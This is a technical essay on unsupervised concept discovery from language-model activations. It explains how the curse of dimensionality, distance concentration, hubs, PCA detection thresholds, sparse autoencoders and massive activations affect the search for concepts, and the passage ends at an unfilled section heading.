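# The curse of dimensionality and feature selection in unsupervised concept discovery from neural network activations

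## Activations, concepts and the curse of dimensionality

Unsupervised concept discovery tries to find out what a trained neural network represents by looking for structure in its activations, the numbers it computes internally, without using labeled examples. These numbers come in vectors thousands of entries long, and methods for finding structure often get worse as the vectors get longer, a problem statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. The usual remedies reduce the number of entries, either by discarding some (feature selection) or by combining them into fewer (projection). But the sparse autoencoder, a leading discovery tool of recent years, increases the number from a few thousand to tens of thousands. Whether that is sensible depends on what information the added entries contain.

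### Activations and the forms of a concept

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its activation. This vector has length d, and each of its entries is called a coordinate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives d = 4,096 for Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters and d = 16,384 for the one with 405 billion. More recent lengths remain in this range, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 4,096 and 7,168 for its two models. The smaller Llama model has 32 layers, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields 32,000 activations, or about 131 million numbers.

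These lengths belong to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds its output to. Inside a layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) expands this vector to 14,336 neurons in the smaller Llama. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a single neuron there can mean something by itself. In the residual stream, by contrast, no operation singles out one axis, and a concept can lie along any direction, spread across all the coordinates.

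A concept here is a property of inputs that a person could name and that the activations encode, such as the text being in French or the sentence mentioning a dog. Barez and colleagues use a broader definition that includes reusable units of information people have no name for. The narrower definition makes discovery methods easier to evaluate, because anyone can check a nameable property against labelled examples.

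Methods differ in the geometric form they look for. The most common is a direction, a fixed vector v such that the dot product v·x grows with the strength of the concept in the activation x. Other methods look for a cluster, a group of activations that lie close together. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026), for instance, assigns every token's activation to one of K codes and treats the tokens that share a code as one concept. A single direction or cluster may not be enough to represent a concept with many values, such as a person's profession, so *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) works with subspaces, each consisting of all linear combinations of a set of basis vectors.

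The days of the week show how the forms overlap. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that models arrange the seven days around a circle, and took the circle to reflect a continuous notion of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this continuity by moving an activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's output hardly changed near each day, then changed quickly between days. Activations for weekday tokens in ordinary web text also fell into seven groups, with empty space between them. So a search for subspaces that returns the plane of the circle and a search for clusters that returns seven groups are both right. A search for single directions would find only part of this structure, such as an axis with Monday towards one end and Thursday towards the other.

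Concept discovery can also split one concept into several parts. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) describe each activation by its region and its offset from that region's centre, allowing ten dimensions of offset per region. In their results, emotions covered several neighbouring regions, so anyone who assumed one cluster per concept would have counted several concepts there.

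### What labels do

Supervised search uses labelled examples to train a probe, usually a linear classifier, that predicts the label from the activation. The labels also let the classifier learn which coordinates to ignore. An unsupervised method can use only the shape of the data, and every coordinate that varies affects that shape, whether or not it is related to the concept.

Semi-supervised search uses only a few labels, or uses labels at only one stage. For example, an experiment in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trains an autoencoder without labels, then uses labels to choose the best one or five units for each of 113 classification tasks.

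Labels can also enter at the scoring stage. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) describes a baseline that sorts token activations into 1,000 clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. To score the clusters, the experimenters matched each labelled concept to the cluster that detected it best on validation data. This is a fair test of whether a good cluster exists, but it doesn't show that someone without labels would have known which one to pick. The more candidate clusters there are, the less the existence of a good one implies that someone could pick it without labels.

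### Features, selection and projection

The word "feature" often causes confusion because it has several meanings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that some interpretability authors use it for a component inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and others for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that it can also mean a node of a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). In statistics, a feature is an input variable, or one column of the data table. The statistical sense suits questions about how many variables a method can handle, so here a feature is any variable that a discovery method receives, whether a coordinate of the activation or a unit that an autoencoder has learned.

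Feature selection keeps some of the columns and drops the rest, whereas projection replaces all the columns with fewer combinations of them. The standard projection is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most (the first principal component, PC1), then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Keeping the first 50 components of a Llama activation leaves 50 numbers, each a weighted sum of all 4,096 coordinates.

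Unlike projection, feature selection depends on the choice of axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-neuron example. If each of two concepts has its own neuron and the activations are then rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts, although no information is lost. Selecting one neuron isolates one concept before the rotation but keeps a mixture of the two afterwards. PCA would find the same components either way, and the distances between points do not change. Selection is therefore most useful when individual columns are meaningful, and by this argument residual-stream coordinates are poorly suited to it.

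Projection has a different weakness. PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, and a concept of interest may account for little of that variation. Gupta and colleagues ran PCA on activations from prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The first component captured almost only the hour, and the day of the week was in the second and third, so keeping only the first component would lose the day.

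### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has coordinates. At most d directions can be perpendicular to one another in d dimensions, so with more concepts than that, some directions overlap, and a reading of one concept picks up some of the others. This is tolerable when concepts are rare. In Shi and colleagues' smallest example, two concepts share a single coordinate, and one adds 1 to it while the other subtracts 1. The sign shows which concept is present, and the reading fails only when both occur and cancel out. If each occurs independently on 1% of inputs, both occur on 1 input in 10,000. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but this can happen even when there are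 enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

If the hypothesis holds, the coordinates are the wrong variables and the right ones are more numerous. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to learn them from unlabelled activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, who released a large open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, describe it as an unsupervised method. It has an encoder, a decoder and a loss. The encoder turns an activation x of length d into a vector z of length m, where m is usually several times d or more:

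z = ReLU(E x + b)

E is a table of learned weights with m rows and d columns, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one latent, the name for a learned unit of the SAE. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

x̂ = D z + c

Column i of D is the direction that latent i contributes when it is active, and c is another offset. The m latents together form the dictionary, and m is its width. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this loss small, on average over a large body of text:

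‖x − x̂‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent strengths multiplied by the constant λ. Without it, nothing would push the SAE towards explaining each activation with only a few latents. Ideally, the penalty would be on the number of active latents, but that number stays the same under almost any small change to the weights, so gradient descent cannot use it. The L1 penalty is a substitute with two side effects. It pulls the strengths below their proper values even when a latent is plainly active. It also lets the SAE reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by making z tiny and the columns of D very long. Builders of SAEs usually prevent this by fixing every column of D at length 1.

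The top-k SAE drops the penalty, so the strengths do not shrink. It computes E x + b, keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, which makes the sparsity exact. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each latent. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) trains these thresholds toward a chosen average number of active latents per token (L0), and the number varies from token to token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports L0 alongside the reconstruction error, divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation.

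Dictionary widths vary greatly between SAEs. The public SAEs in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) include dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents for Llama 3.1 8B and one of about 65,000 for Mistral-7B. For Gemma-2-2B, where d is 2,304, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* lists widths from 16,000 to a million, or roughly 7 to more than 430 times d.

### Several effects under one name

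The mathematician Richard Bellman coined "the curse of dimensionality" while working on dynamic programming, a way of solving a decision problem in stages. He was concerned with how quickly the number of points needed to cover a space grows with its dimension. Covering the interval from 0 to 1 at a spacing of 0.01 takes about 100 points, while covering a ten-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes about 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. The phrase now also refers to other effects, which need not occur together. Houle, Kriegel and colleagues (2010), in *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, distinguish three that affect the search for groups in data.

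As the number of features grows, the distances from a given point to its nearest and farthest points may become almost equal. This effect, called distance concentration, may not occur in data made of well-separated groups.

An irrelevant feature has the same distribution whether or not the concept is present, so it adds only noise to every comparison. However, a feature that is irrelevant to one concept may define another.

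Redundant features repeat information that other features carry, so the data's intrinsic dimension (the number of variables needed to describe where the data lie) is well below d. Houle and colleagues note that distances can lose contrast among correlated features too, although people often cite low intrinsic dimension as a reason not to worry about the curse of dimensionality.

According to Houle and colleagues, many publications conflate the first two effects. Contrast can be poor even when every feature is relevant, and good even when many are irrelevant. We therefore can't infer poor contrast between activations from d = 4,096 alone. Two layers with the same number of dimensions could behave quite differently, depending on how many coordinates carry the concept and how strongly.

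A researcher with 2,000 unlabelled texts and one Llama activation for each might want to know what distinctions the model makes among them. Reducing the activations to 50 principal components would make clustering fast and remove much of the noise, but it would also remove any concept whose direction varies too little to be among the first 50. Using all 4,096 coordinates keeps all the information, but the distances between texts then also reflect length, topic, tone and every other way the texts differ. A dictionary of 65,000 latents may contain one that matches the concept almost exactly. But if 50 latents are active on each text, the average latent is active on only one or two of the 2,000 texts, and without labels the researcher can't tell which latent to examine. The method will return groups or directions from any of these feature sets, so the researcher has to choose one without knowing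 which features carry the concept.

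## How uninformative features hide groups and directions

One irrelevant feature does little harm to a search for concepts, but thousands can hide a concept that would be obvious from the relevant features alone. The number needed to hide it depends on how strongly the concept separates the data and on whether the method compares individual points or pools information from many points.

### Distance concentration

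The standard result on distances in many dimensions comes from Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* They considered a fixed number of data points and a query point chosen independently of them. Let D be the distance from the query to a random data point, E[·] an average and p any positive constant. They proved that if

var(Dᵖ / E[Dᵖ]) → 0 as d → ∞,

then for every ε > 0

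P(farthest distance ≤ (1 + ε) × nearest distance) → 1.

If the spread of the distances becomes negligible compared with their average, the farthest point is barely farther away than the nearest. This is because each distance (raised to the power p) divided by its average then tends to 1. With a fixed number of points, the smallest and largest of these ratios also tend to 1, and therefore so does the largest distance divided by the smallest.

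Independent features satisfy the condition because a squared distance is then a sum of d separate terms. Its average grows in proportion to d, but its standard deviation grows only as √d. For two points whose features are independent standard normal numbers, the average squared distance is 2d and the standard deviation is √(8d). The ratio of the standard deviation to the average is therefore √(2/d), which is 45% at d = 10 and 2.2% at d = 4,096.

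In practice, distances lose contrast even with few dimensions. Beyer and colleagues simulated a million points with independent uniform features and measured the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest from 1,000 query points. The ratio was around ten million in one dimension. It had dropped by six orders of magnitude at ten dimensions and was only four at 20.

Contrast can also fall when features are correlated. In another simulation, each feature was half the previous one plus a new random number, so every pair of features was correlated. The contrast fell almost exactly as it had with independent features. But when the points lay on a two-dimensional plane inside the larger space, the contrast stayed at its two-dimensional level however many features there were. The loss of contrast therefore depends on how many independent ways the data vary, which is at most d.

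The theorem also doesn't apply to data made of groups that differ in every feature. Suppose two groups of equal size have noise of variance 1 in each feature, and their averages differ by 2 in every feature. The average squared distance is then 2d between points in the same group and 6d between points in different groups, so the relative spread of squared distances settles near 0.5 instead of going to zero. Points in the other group stay about 1.7 (√3) times as far away as points in the same group, and this difference becomes easier to see as d grows because the random variation around it shrinks.

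Beyer and colleagues recognised this exception. They wrote that if the query falls inside a cluster, the sensible answer is the whole cluster, since its members are all at nearly the same distance from the query. If the query falls outside every cluster, the theorem applies again, but to the choice of the nearest cluster.

Another reason the theorem does not settle whether a search for groups will work is that it concerns the ratio of distances, while many methods use only their order. A method that collects all points within a fixed radius needs contrast, because without it a slightly wrong radius returns either nothing or everything. A method that takes the ten nearest points needs only the right points to be nearest, even if by a very small margin.

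### Relevant and irrelevant features

Houle and colleagues tested how well the order of distances is preserved, using artificial data where they controlled which features were relevant. Most of their data sets had 10,000 points in 100 clusters of about 100 points each. The number of features doubled at each step, from 10 to 640, and each smaller data set consisted of the first columns of the larger ones. If a feature was relevant to a cluster, the cluster's members had normally distributed values on it, with a mean and spread specific to that cluster. If it was irrelevant, their values were uniform random numbers between 0 and 1.

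In one series, every feature was relevant to every cluster. In another, each cluster had its own random half of the features. In a third, only the first ten features were relevant, so the version with 640 features had 630 columns of noise.

For each point, the experimenters ranked all the others by distance and scored the ranking by its ROC AUC. The ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the same cluster ranks ahead of a randomly chosen point outside it. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means one no better than chance.

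The contrast between nearest and farthest distances shrank in all these series, as concentration would predict. Clusters still became easier to separate as features were added when all features were relevant, but when only ten were relevant, the rankings' average ROC AUC at 640 features was below 0.6. The proportion of relevant features can explain this difference, since both data sets had the same number of features and both showed concentration.

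Houle and colleagues also tried changing the similarity measure without changing the features. They compared two points by counting how many of their s nearest neighbours they shared, rather than by distance. Two members of a cluster should share many neighbours even if they are not especially close to each other. This improved the rankings considerably where the original distances already carried some information about the clusters. It failed on the data with ten relevant features, where ranking quality stayed below 0.6, because the lists of neighbours were close to random.

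The best value of s on the half-relevant data was about the size of a cluster, which someone looking for unknown concepts would not know in advance. On the real data tested, which included images of handwritten digits, even larger values worked best. So the exact value of s may matter little, but only when the groups are already visible.

### How much separation is enough

"Mostly irrelevant" is a vague description, and a strong concept might survive more noise than a weak one. Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse Revisited*, worked out the balance exactly for three points. Take a point x, a companion y that is truly close to it and a stranger z that is truly farther away. Independent noise with variance σ² and fourth moment μ₄ (the average of its fourth power) then disturbs every feature of all three. When d is large, the probability that x is still closer to y than to z is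 approximately

Φ( (‖x − z‖² − ‖x − y‖²) / √(2d(μ₄ + 3σ⁴) + 8σ²S) ),

where S = ‖x − y‖² + ‖x − z‖² − (x − y)·(x − z), and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. The numerator is the true gap in squared distance. The denominator is the random variation in the observed gap.

For normal noise with variance 1, μ₄ is 3. If the companion also coincides with x before the noise, the expression simplifies to

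Φ( gap / √(12d + 8 × gap) ).

The square root arises because noise adds about 2d to both squared distances, and this common part cancels when we compare them. Only the fluctuations remain, and they grow as √d. Vandaele and colleagues proved that, as long as the true difference on any single feature stays bounded, the probability that the companion is closer tends to 1 if the gap grows faster than √d. If the gap grows more slowly, the probability tends to one half. The noise variance affects this probability at any particular d but not which limit applies.

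Suppose ten features are relevant and the companion and stranger differ by 2 on each, so the gap is 10 × 2² = 40. With only those ten features, the formula gives a probability of about 0.97, though it is only approximate when d is this small. The table shows how the probability changes as the total number of features grows, and compares this with two cases in which every feature is relevant.

| Features (d) | Ten relevant, each separated by 2 | All relevant, each separated by 2 | All relevant, each separated by 0.2 |
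|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.85 | above 0.999 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | above 0.999 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | above 0.999 | 0.87 |

When every feature is separated by 2, the gap is 4d and the companion is practically certain to be closer. In the last column, the separation is only 0.2, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. Each feature is nearly useless alone, but the gap still grows in proportion to d and eventually exceeds the noise. At d = 1,000, the first and last columns have the same gap of 40 and so the same probability. Beyond that, extra features raise the probability in the last column and lower it in the first.

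These probabilities are less favourable than they may seem, because a real search involves many strangers. At d = 100, each stranger has a 15% chance of being closer than a given companion, so about 150 of 1,000 strangers will be closer on average.

Counting relevant coordinates would be misleading for activations in the residual stream, because rotating the axes changes the count but not the distances. How often the companion is closer depends on the total squared separation, which is about 40 both for a difference of 2 on each of ten coordinates and for a difference of 0.1 on each of 4,096 coordinates. In the second case every coordinate is relevant, yet the companion is closer only 57% of the time at d = 4,096. Reaching 95% at the same d would require a total squared separation of about 376, equivalent to 94 features separated by 2.

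The formula assumes that the noise is independent and equally strong in every feature. But in activations, much of the variation that hides a concept comes from other concepts and is correlated across coordinates. If all of the variation hiding a concept were spread evenly over 200 directions, d should be 200, and the probability in our example would be about 0.78 instead of 0.57. Using the model's full vector length as d can therefore overstate the problem. However, Vandaele and colleagues point out that their conditions are hard to check in practice, since the analyst may not know whether any features are irrelevant.

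Their experiments also show, more clearly than the clusters do, that the nearest neighbour can be correct even when distances concentrate. They placed the companion and query at the origin and gave the stranger the value k^(−1/α) on feature k, so each later feature added less separation. The gap then grows roughly as d^(1 − 2/α), which matches √d exactly when α = 4. Over 5,000 draws of noise, the contrast between distances went to zero for every finite α they tried, but the choice of nearest neighbour became reliably correct when α was above 4 and random when it was below 4.

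Projecting the data to fewer dimensions before measuring distances does not reliably avoid the problem. In a follow-up experiment, the same researchers placed 25 points evenly along a line, added noise in up to 10,000 dimensions and tested whether six methods, including PCA, could recover the order of the points. Except for an autoencoder that had trouble converging, the methods did better with more dimensions when α was above 4 and worse when it was below, the same boundary as for neighbours. Spectral clustering, which projects the data using a table of similarities before grouping them, showed a similar pattern on two groups of 25 points, separating them perfectly at α = 5 and increasingly failing at α = 3.

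A projection estimated from noisy data can thus be as noisy as the distances it was meant to correct. However, 25 is a very small number of points. When Vandaele and colleagues repeated the α = 3 experiment with 50 and 100 points, PCA scored higher and began to decline only at higher dimensions. But UMAP, a popular method for visualizing high-dimensional data, did worse with more points at the settings they used.

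### Hubs

Errors in nearest-neighbour lists affect some points more than others. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) counts how many times each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always k, because every point has k nearest neighbours. But in high dimensions a few points, called hubs, appear in very many lists, and many points, called antihubs, appear in few or none.

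They generated 10,000 points with independent normal features and measured the skewness of these counts for k = 5. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive for one with a long upper tail. The counts had a skewness of 0.12 at 3 dimensions, 2.06 at 20 and 19.2 at 100. With uniform features, the skewness rose less, from 0.12 to 5.4.

Hubs are points that happen to be closer than usual to the centre of the data. In many dimensions, normally distributed points lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √d from the centre, but the shell has some thickness. When d = 100, a point two standard deviations closer to the centre than is typical has an average distance of about 13.1 to the other points, compared with 14.1 for a typical point. The distances from either point have a standard deviation of only about 0.9, so the central point is closer to the others by a full standard deviation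 on average. Because only the very smallest distances put a point on another point's nearest-neighbour list, the central point appears on many more lists. Radovanović and colleagues proved that this difference in average distance keeps growing with dimension once d is large enough.

Hubs can appear without any irrelevant features, but irrelevant features make them more likely by adding independent variation. Across 50 real data sets, the skewness of the counts had a rank correlation of 0.62 with d and 0.80 with an estimate of the intrinsic dimension. In a data set of 2,000 handwritten digits with 216 features and an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 8, shuffling the values within each column raised the skewness from 0.83 to 5.49. Shuffling leaves each feature's distribution unchanged but destroys the relationships between features.

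This also explains why PCA often fails to remove hubs. As Radovanović and colleagues kept fewer components, the skewness hardly changed until the number of components approached the intrinsic dimension, and then it fell suddenly. Below that point, the projection can discard real structure along with the hubs. Comparing points by angle produced no hubs when the features were independent, normal and centred on zero, because no direction is then more central than any other. The researchers did not expect most practical data to be so symmetrical.

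In clustering, hubs blur the boundaries between groups. To measure this, Radovanović and colleagues used the silhouette coefficient, (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the closest other cluster. Higher values mean a better fit. On several high-dimensional data sets, hubs and antihubs both scored worse than randomly chosen points. A hub is close to other clusters as well as its own, so b is small, whereas an antihub is far from its own cluster, so a is large. Removing outliers before clustering, as analysts often do, would leave the hubs in place.

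The effect of hubs on semi-supervised methods depends on which points have labels. Label spreading builds a graph in which nearby points have strong connections, then passes the known labels along those connections to the unlabelled points. Radovanović and colleagues tested it with labels on between 1% and 10% of the points. When labels were scarce, labelling the hubs first generally gave better accuracy than labelling random points, because each hub influences many others. Labelling antihubs first was much worse, and needed far more labels to match the accuracy of random labelling.

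If only a few activations can be labelled, labelling the hubs carries a risk, because a hub with misleading neighbours would spread its error widely. In the 50 data sets, the proportion of neighbours with mismatched labels had almost no correlation with intrinsic dimension (0.03), but it correlated strongly with how often points in the same cluster belonged to different classes (0.85). High dimension tended to concentrate the mismatches on the hubs without increasing the total, so a few points accounted for many of the errors.

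### Estimating a direction

Nearest-neighbour methods compare points two at a time, which makes poor use of the data. In the example with ten features separated by 2, the group averages are √40, or about 6.3, apart. If we knew both averages, we could assign each point to the closer one and be right 99.9% of the time, whether d was 10 or 10,000. Irrelevant features leave the information about the groups intact but make it hard to find the direction that separates them, especially without labels. The simplest unsupervised approach is to look for a direction in which the data have unusually high variance.

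The spiked covariance model describes when this works. In the notation of Johnstone and Lu (2009), in *Sparse Principal Components Analysis*, each sample is

xᵢ = vᵢρ + σzᵢ,

where ρ is a fixed direction, vᵢ is the random strength of the signal in sample i and zᵢ is noise with variance 1 in every feature. Along ρ the variance is higher than elsewhere, and this excess is the spike. PC1, the direction of greatest variance in the sample, is the natural estimate of ρ.

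Johnstone and Lu proved that, for a signal of fixed strength, the angle between PC1 and ρ shrinks to zero as the number of samples n grows if and only if d/n goes to zero. If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of samples, some error remains however much data there is. They explain that when there are enough directions, one will have a large variance in the sample by chance, and PC1 will lean towards it.

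Chance alone can produce large variances in a sample. If there is no signal and the true variance is 1 in every direction, the largest sample variance tends to (1 + √(d/n))². With d = 4,096 dimensions and n = 1,000 samples, this is about 9.1, so an analyst who ran PCA on pure noise might mistake the first component for a discovery. With a million samples, the figure is 1.13.

A signal has to rise above this background to be visible. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, located the boundary. Let s be the variance that the signal adds along its direction, in units of the noise variance. They showed that the largest variance in the sample separates from the rest only if

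s > √(d/n).

Their proof covers complex-valued normal data with at least as many samples as features, and they conjectured the same threshold for real-valued data. Later work in random matrix theory confirmed it for real data, also with fewer samples than features, and extended it from the size of PC1's variance to its direction. Writing c for d/n, the angle θ between PC1 and the true direction satisfies, in the limit of large d and n,

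cos²θ = (1 − c/s²) / (1 + c/s) if s > √c,

and cos²θ = 0 otherwise. Below the threshold, PC1 is at right angles to the signal and carries no information about it. *Consistency of Sparse PCA in High Dimension, Low Sample Size Contexts* (2011) refers to this kind of failure as strong inconsistency, and it found the failure under a broad range of conditions with small spikes.

For activations of length 4,096, the threshold with 1,000 samples is √4.096, or about 2.02, so the concept has to add about twice the noise variance along its direction. With a million samples, the threshold is 0.064, so 6.4% of the noise variance is enough. Using 1,000 times as many samples lowers the threshold by a factor of about 32, because the threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

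Passing the threshold does not guarantee an accurate direction. Johnstone and Lu simulated 1,024 samples with 2,048 features and a signal with s = 100, far above the threshold of 1.4. PC1 captured the true signal's three peaks but was visibly noisy everywhere else. The formula gives an angle of about 8 degrees between PC1 and the true signal, which corresponds to an average squared error of 0.00097 per feature when PC1 is scaled to the length of the signal. They measured the same error. When they ran PCA on only the 372 coordinates with the most variance, the error was 13 times smaller. This remedy requires a basis that concentrates the signal in a few coordinates. Johnstone and Lu used wavelets for this, and *Sparse Principal Component Analysis via Wavelets for Distributed Data* (2026) still does.

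In the earlier example, two groups differ by 2 on ten features. If the groups are equally large, each relevant feature contributes a variance of 1, so s = 10. With 1,000 activations of length 4,096, the formula gives a rough estimate of 34 degrees for the angle between PC1 and the true direction. At that angle, projecting new activations onto PC1 would keep the group averages 5.2 noise standard deviations apart, and a cut halfway between them would sort about 99.5% correctly. On the same data, an activation is closer to a member of its own group than to a member of the other group only 57% of the time. PCA does better because it uses all 1,000 activations to estimate a single direction, which partly averages out their noise.

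This is consistent with the experiments in which PCA failed at the same boundary as the neighbours, because those kept the number of samples fixed at 25. For fixed n, the PCA threshold √(d/n) grows as √d, just like the gap that neighbours need, so both fail as d increases. But the PCA threshold also falls as n grows, while the formula for neighbours doesn't contain n. This fits Vandaele and colleagues' finding that PCA kept working up to a larger d with 50 and 100 points.

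Rare concepts are harder to find with PCA because a concept that is almost always absent adds little variance. If only 1% of the activations belonged to the second group, s would fall from 10 to about 0.4. With 1,000 samples, that is well below the threshold of 2.02, so PC1 would carry no information about the concept. With a million samples, PC1 would be within about 11 degrees of the right direction. The separation between the groups is the same in all these cases, so PCA can miss a concept in a small sample even if the concept is very distinct whenever it occurs.

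These calculations are for independent samples. A million token activations from 1,000 texts contain less information than a million independent samples, because tokens from the same text share a topic, a language and a style. The threshold for text-level concepts could be much closer to the one for 1,000 samples.

The model also assumes that the concept is the only source of variance besides uniform noise. Johnstone and Lu extended their analysis to several signals, and their bound on the error of PC1 grows as the variances of the two strongest signals approach each other. PC1 can be a mixture of the two signals when their variances are nearly equal, but it follows the stronger one when they are far apart, and more samples then only make PC1 a more accurate estimate of that signal. In real activations, a few directions often have far more variance than all the others, so PC1 may reveal nothing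 about the concept of interest even when n is very large.

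## How a few very large directions distort the search

A single direction can hold nearly all the variance of a model's activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured ten language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B, and found that the first principal component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. This component carries very little information about what a text means.

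Such uneven variance also changes what distances measure. If independent normal features have different variances λ₁, …, λ_d, the relative spread of squared distances is no longer √(2/d) but √(2/d_eff), where

d_eff = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

When one direction holds 97% of the variance, d_eff is only about 1.06, even if the activations have thousands of coordinates. Distances then have plenty of contrast, but nearly all of it comes from differences along that one direction.

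### Intrinsic dimension

Unlike d_eff, intrinsic dimension does not depend on how much each variable varies. A common estimator, TwoNN, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest neighbour. If the points evenly fill D dimensions, the number within a radius r grows as r^D, and the median ratio is 2^(1/D). This median is 1.41 for D = 2, 1.035 for D = 20 and 1.0002 for D = 4,096.

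Estimates of intrinsic dimension for language models are far below d. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of 19 to 22 in six models with d between 768 and 2,048, which is 1–3% of d. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives a typical range of 5 to 38 for d between 768 and 4,096. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026), every model had d above 3,500 and an intrinsic dimension orders of magnitude smaller, peaking in the middle layers. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) examines the tokens within single prompts and reports a peak in early to middle layers. Shuffling the tokens raised the estimates.

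An intrinsic dimension of 20 is still enough to cause trouble for distances, as the simulation with a million uniform points showed.

It also doesn't mean that 20 principal components would be enough, because a curved surface with few intrinsic dimensions can still bend through many linear ones. A circle, for example, has one intrinsic dimension but needs two coordinates. After setting PC1 aside, Delisle and Tan found that the next 64 components left between 34% and 74% of the remaining variance unexplained, depending on the model.

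The estimates also depend on the choice of texts. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) showed this with samples of 10,000 activations, each taken at a noun. The number of different nouns, n, varied from 1 to 10,000, and each noun occurred m = 10,000/n times. The estimator compares the distances to a point's k-th and (k/2)-th neighbours. If k is below m, both neighbours can be the same noun in other contexts, and the estimate describes how context changes one word. If k/2 is at least m, both must be different nouns, and the estimate describes the variety among nouns. The estimates rose between k = m and k = 2m, as this argument predicts.

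In natural text, nouns seemed to have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions, but the order reversed when Osman and colleagues gave both classes 25 words with 400 examples each. They also cite work by Schulte and Rügamer in which common estimators failed to track the true intrinsic dimension. The evidence that activations occupy far fewer than d dimensions is still fairly consistent, but I would not use any single estimate to decide how many components to keep.

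### Massive activations and rogue dimensions

Large directions first attracted attention because they made unrelated words look alike. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied cosine similarity, which is a sum over coordinates:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + … + u_dv_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine similarity between two activation vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate, so Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) could measure how much each coordinate contributed. In the later layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, they found that between one and five of the 768 coordinates dominated the sum, and they called these rogue dimensions. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens.

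The rogue dimensions also varied from token to token, so they could change which pairs were most alike, whereas a large constant would only raise every similarity. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones. The rogue dimensions correlated strongly with token position and punctuation, and they affected the models' predictions much less than they affected the similarities.

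Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described a more extreme case in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They used "activation" for a single number in the vector, and called it massive if its size exceeded 100 and was at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was around 2,600, against a median of 0.2. Massive activations occurred in only two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly at layer 2 and stayed almost constant until layer 30.

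The model depends on these massive values even though they carry little information about the input. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Accuracy stayed at 69% when they instead replaced the four values with their averages over other texts. Later layers attend heavily to the tokens with massive values, and the values seem to work as built-in constants.

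In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations to a single MLP, where one coordinate of the input triggers them when it passes a threshold. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes values in Gemma 3 that were too large for a common 16-bit number format and became infinities.

A constant can create variance if it is present on only some tokens. Suppose one token in 128 has the average massive values of LLaMA2-7B, 2,557 and −1,507, and the other tokens have values near zero in those two coordinates. The variance along their joint direction is then

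(1/128) × (127/128) × (2,557² + 1,507²) ≈ 68,000.

If the other 4,094 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 0.5, their variances add up to only about 1,000. A single direction therefore accounts for more than 98% of the variance, although 127 of the 128 tokens hardly differ along it. The distances between ordinary tokens could still be informative in such a model.

### What a dominant PC1 does to a sparse autoencoder

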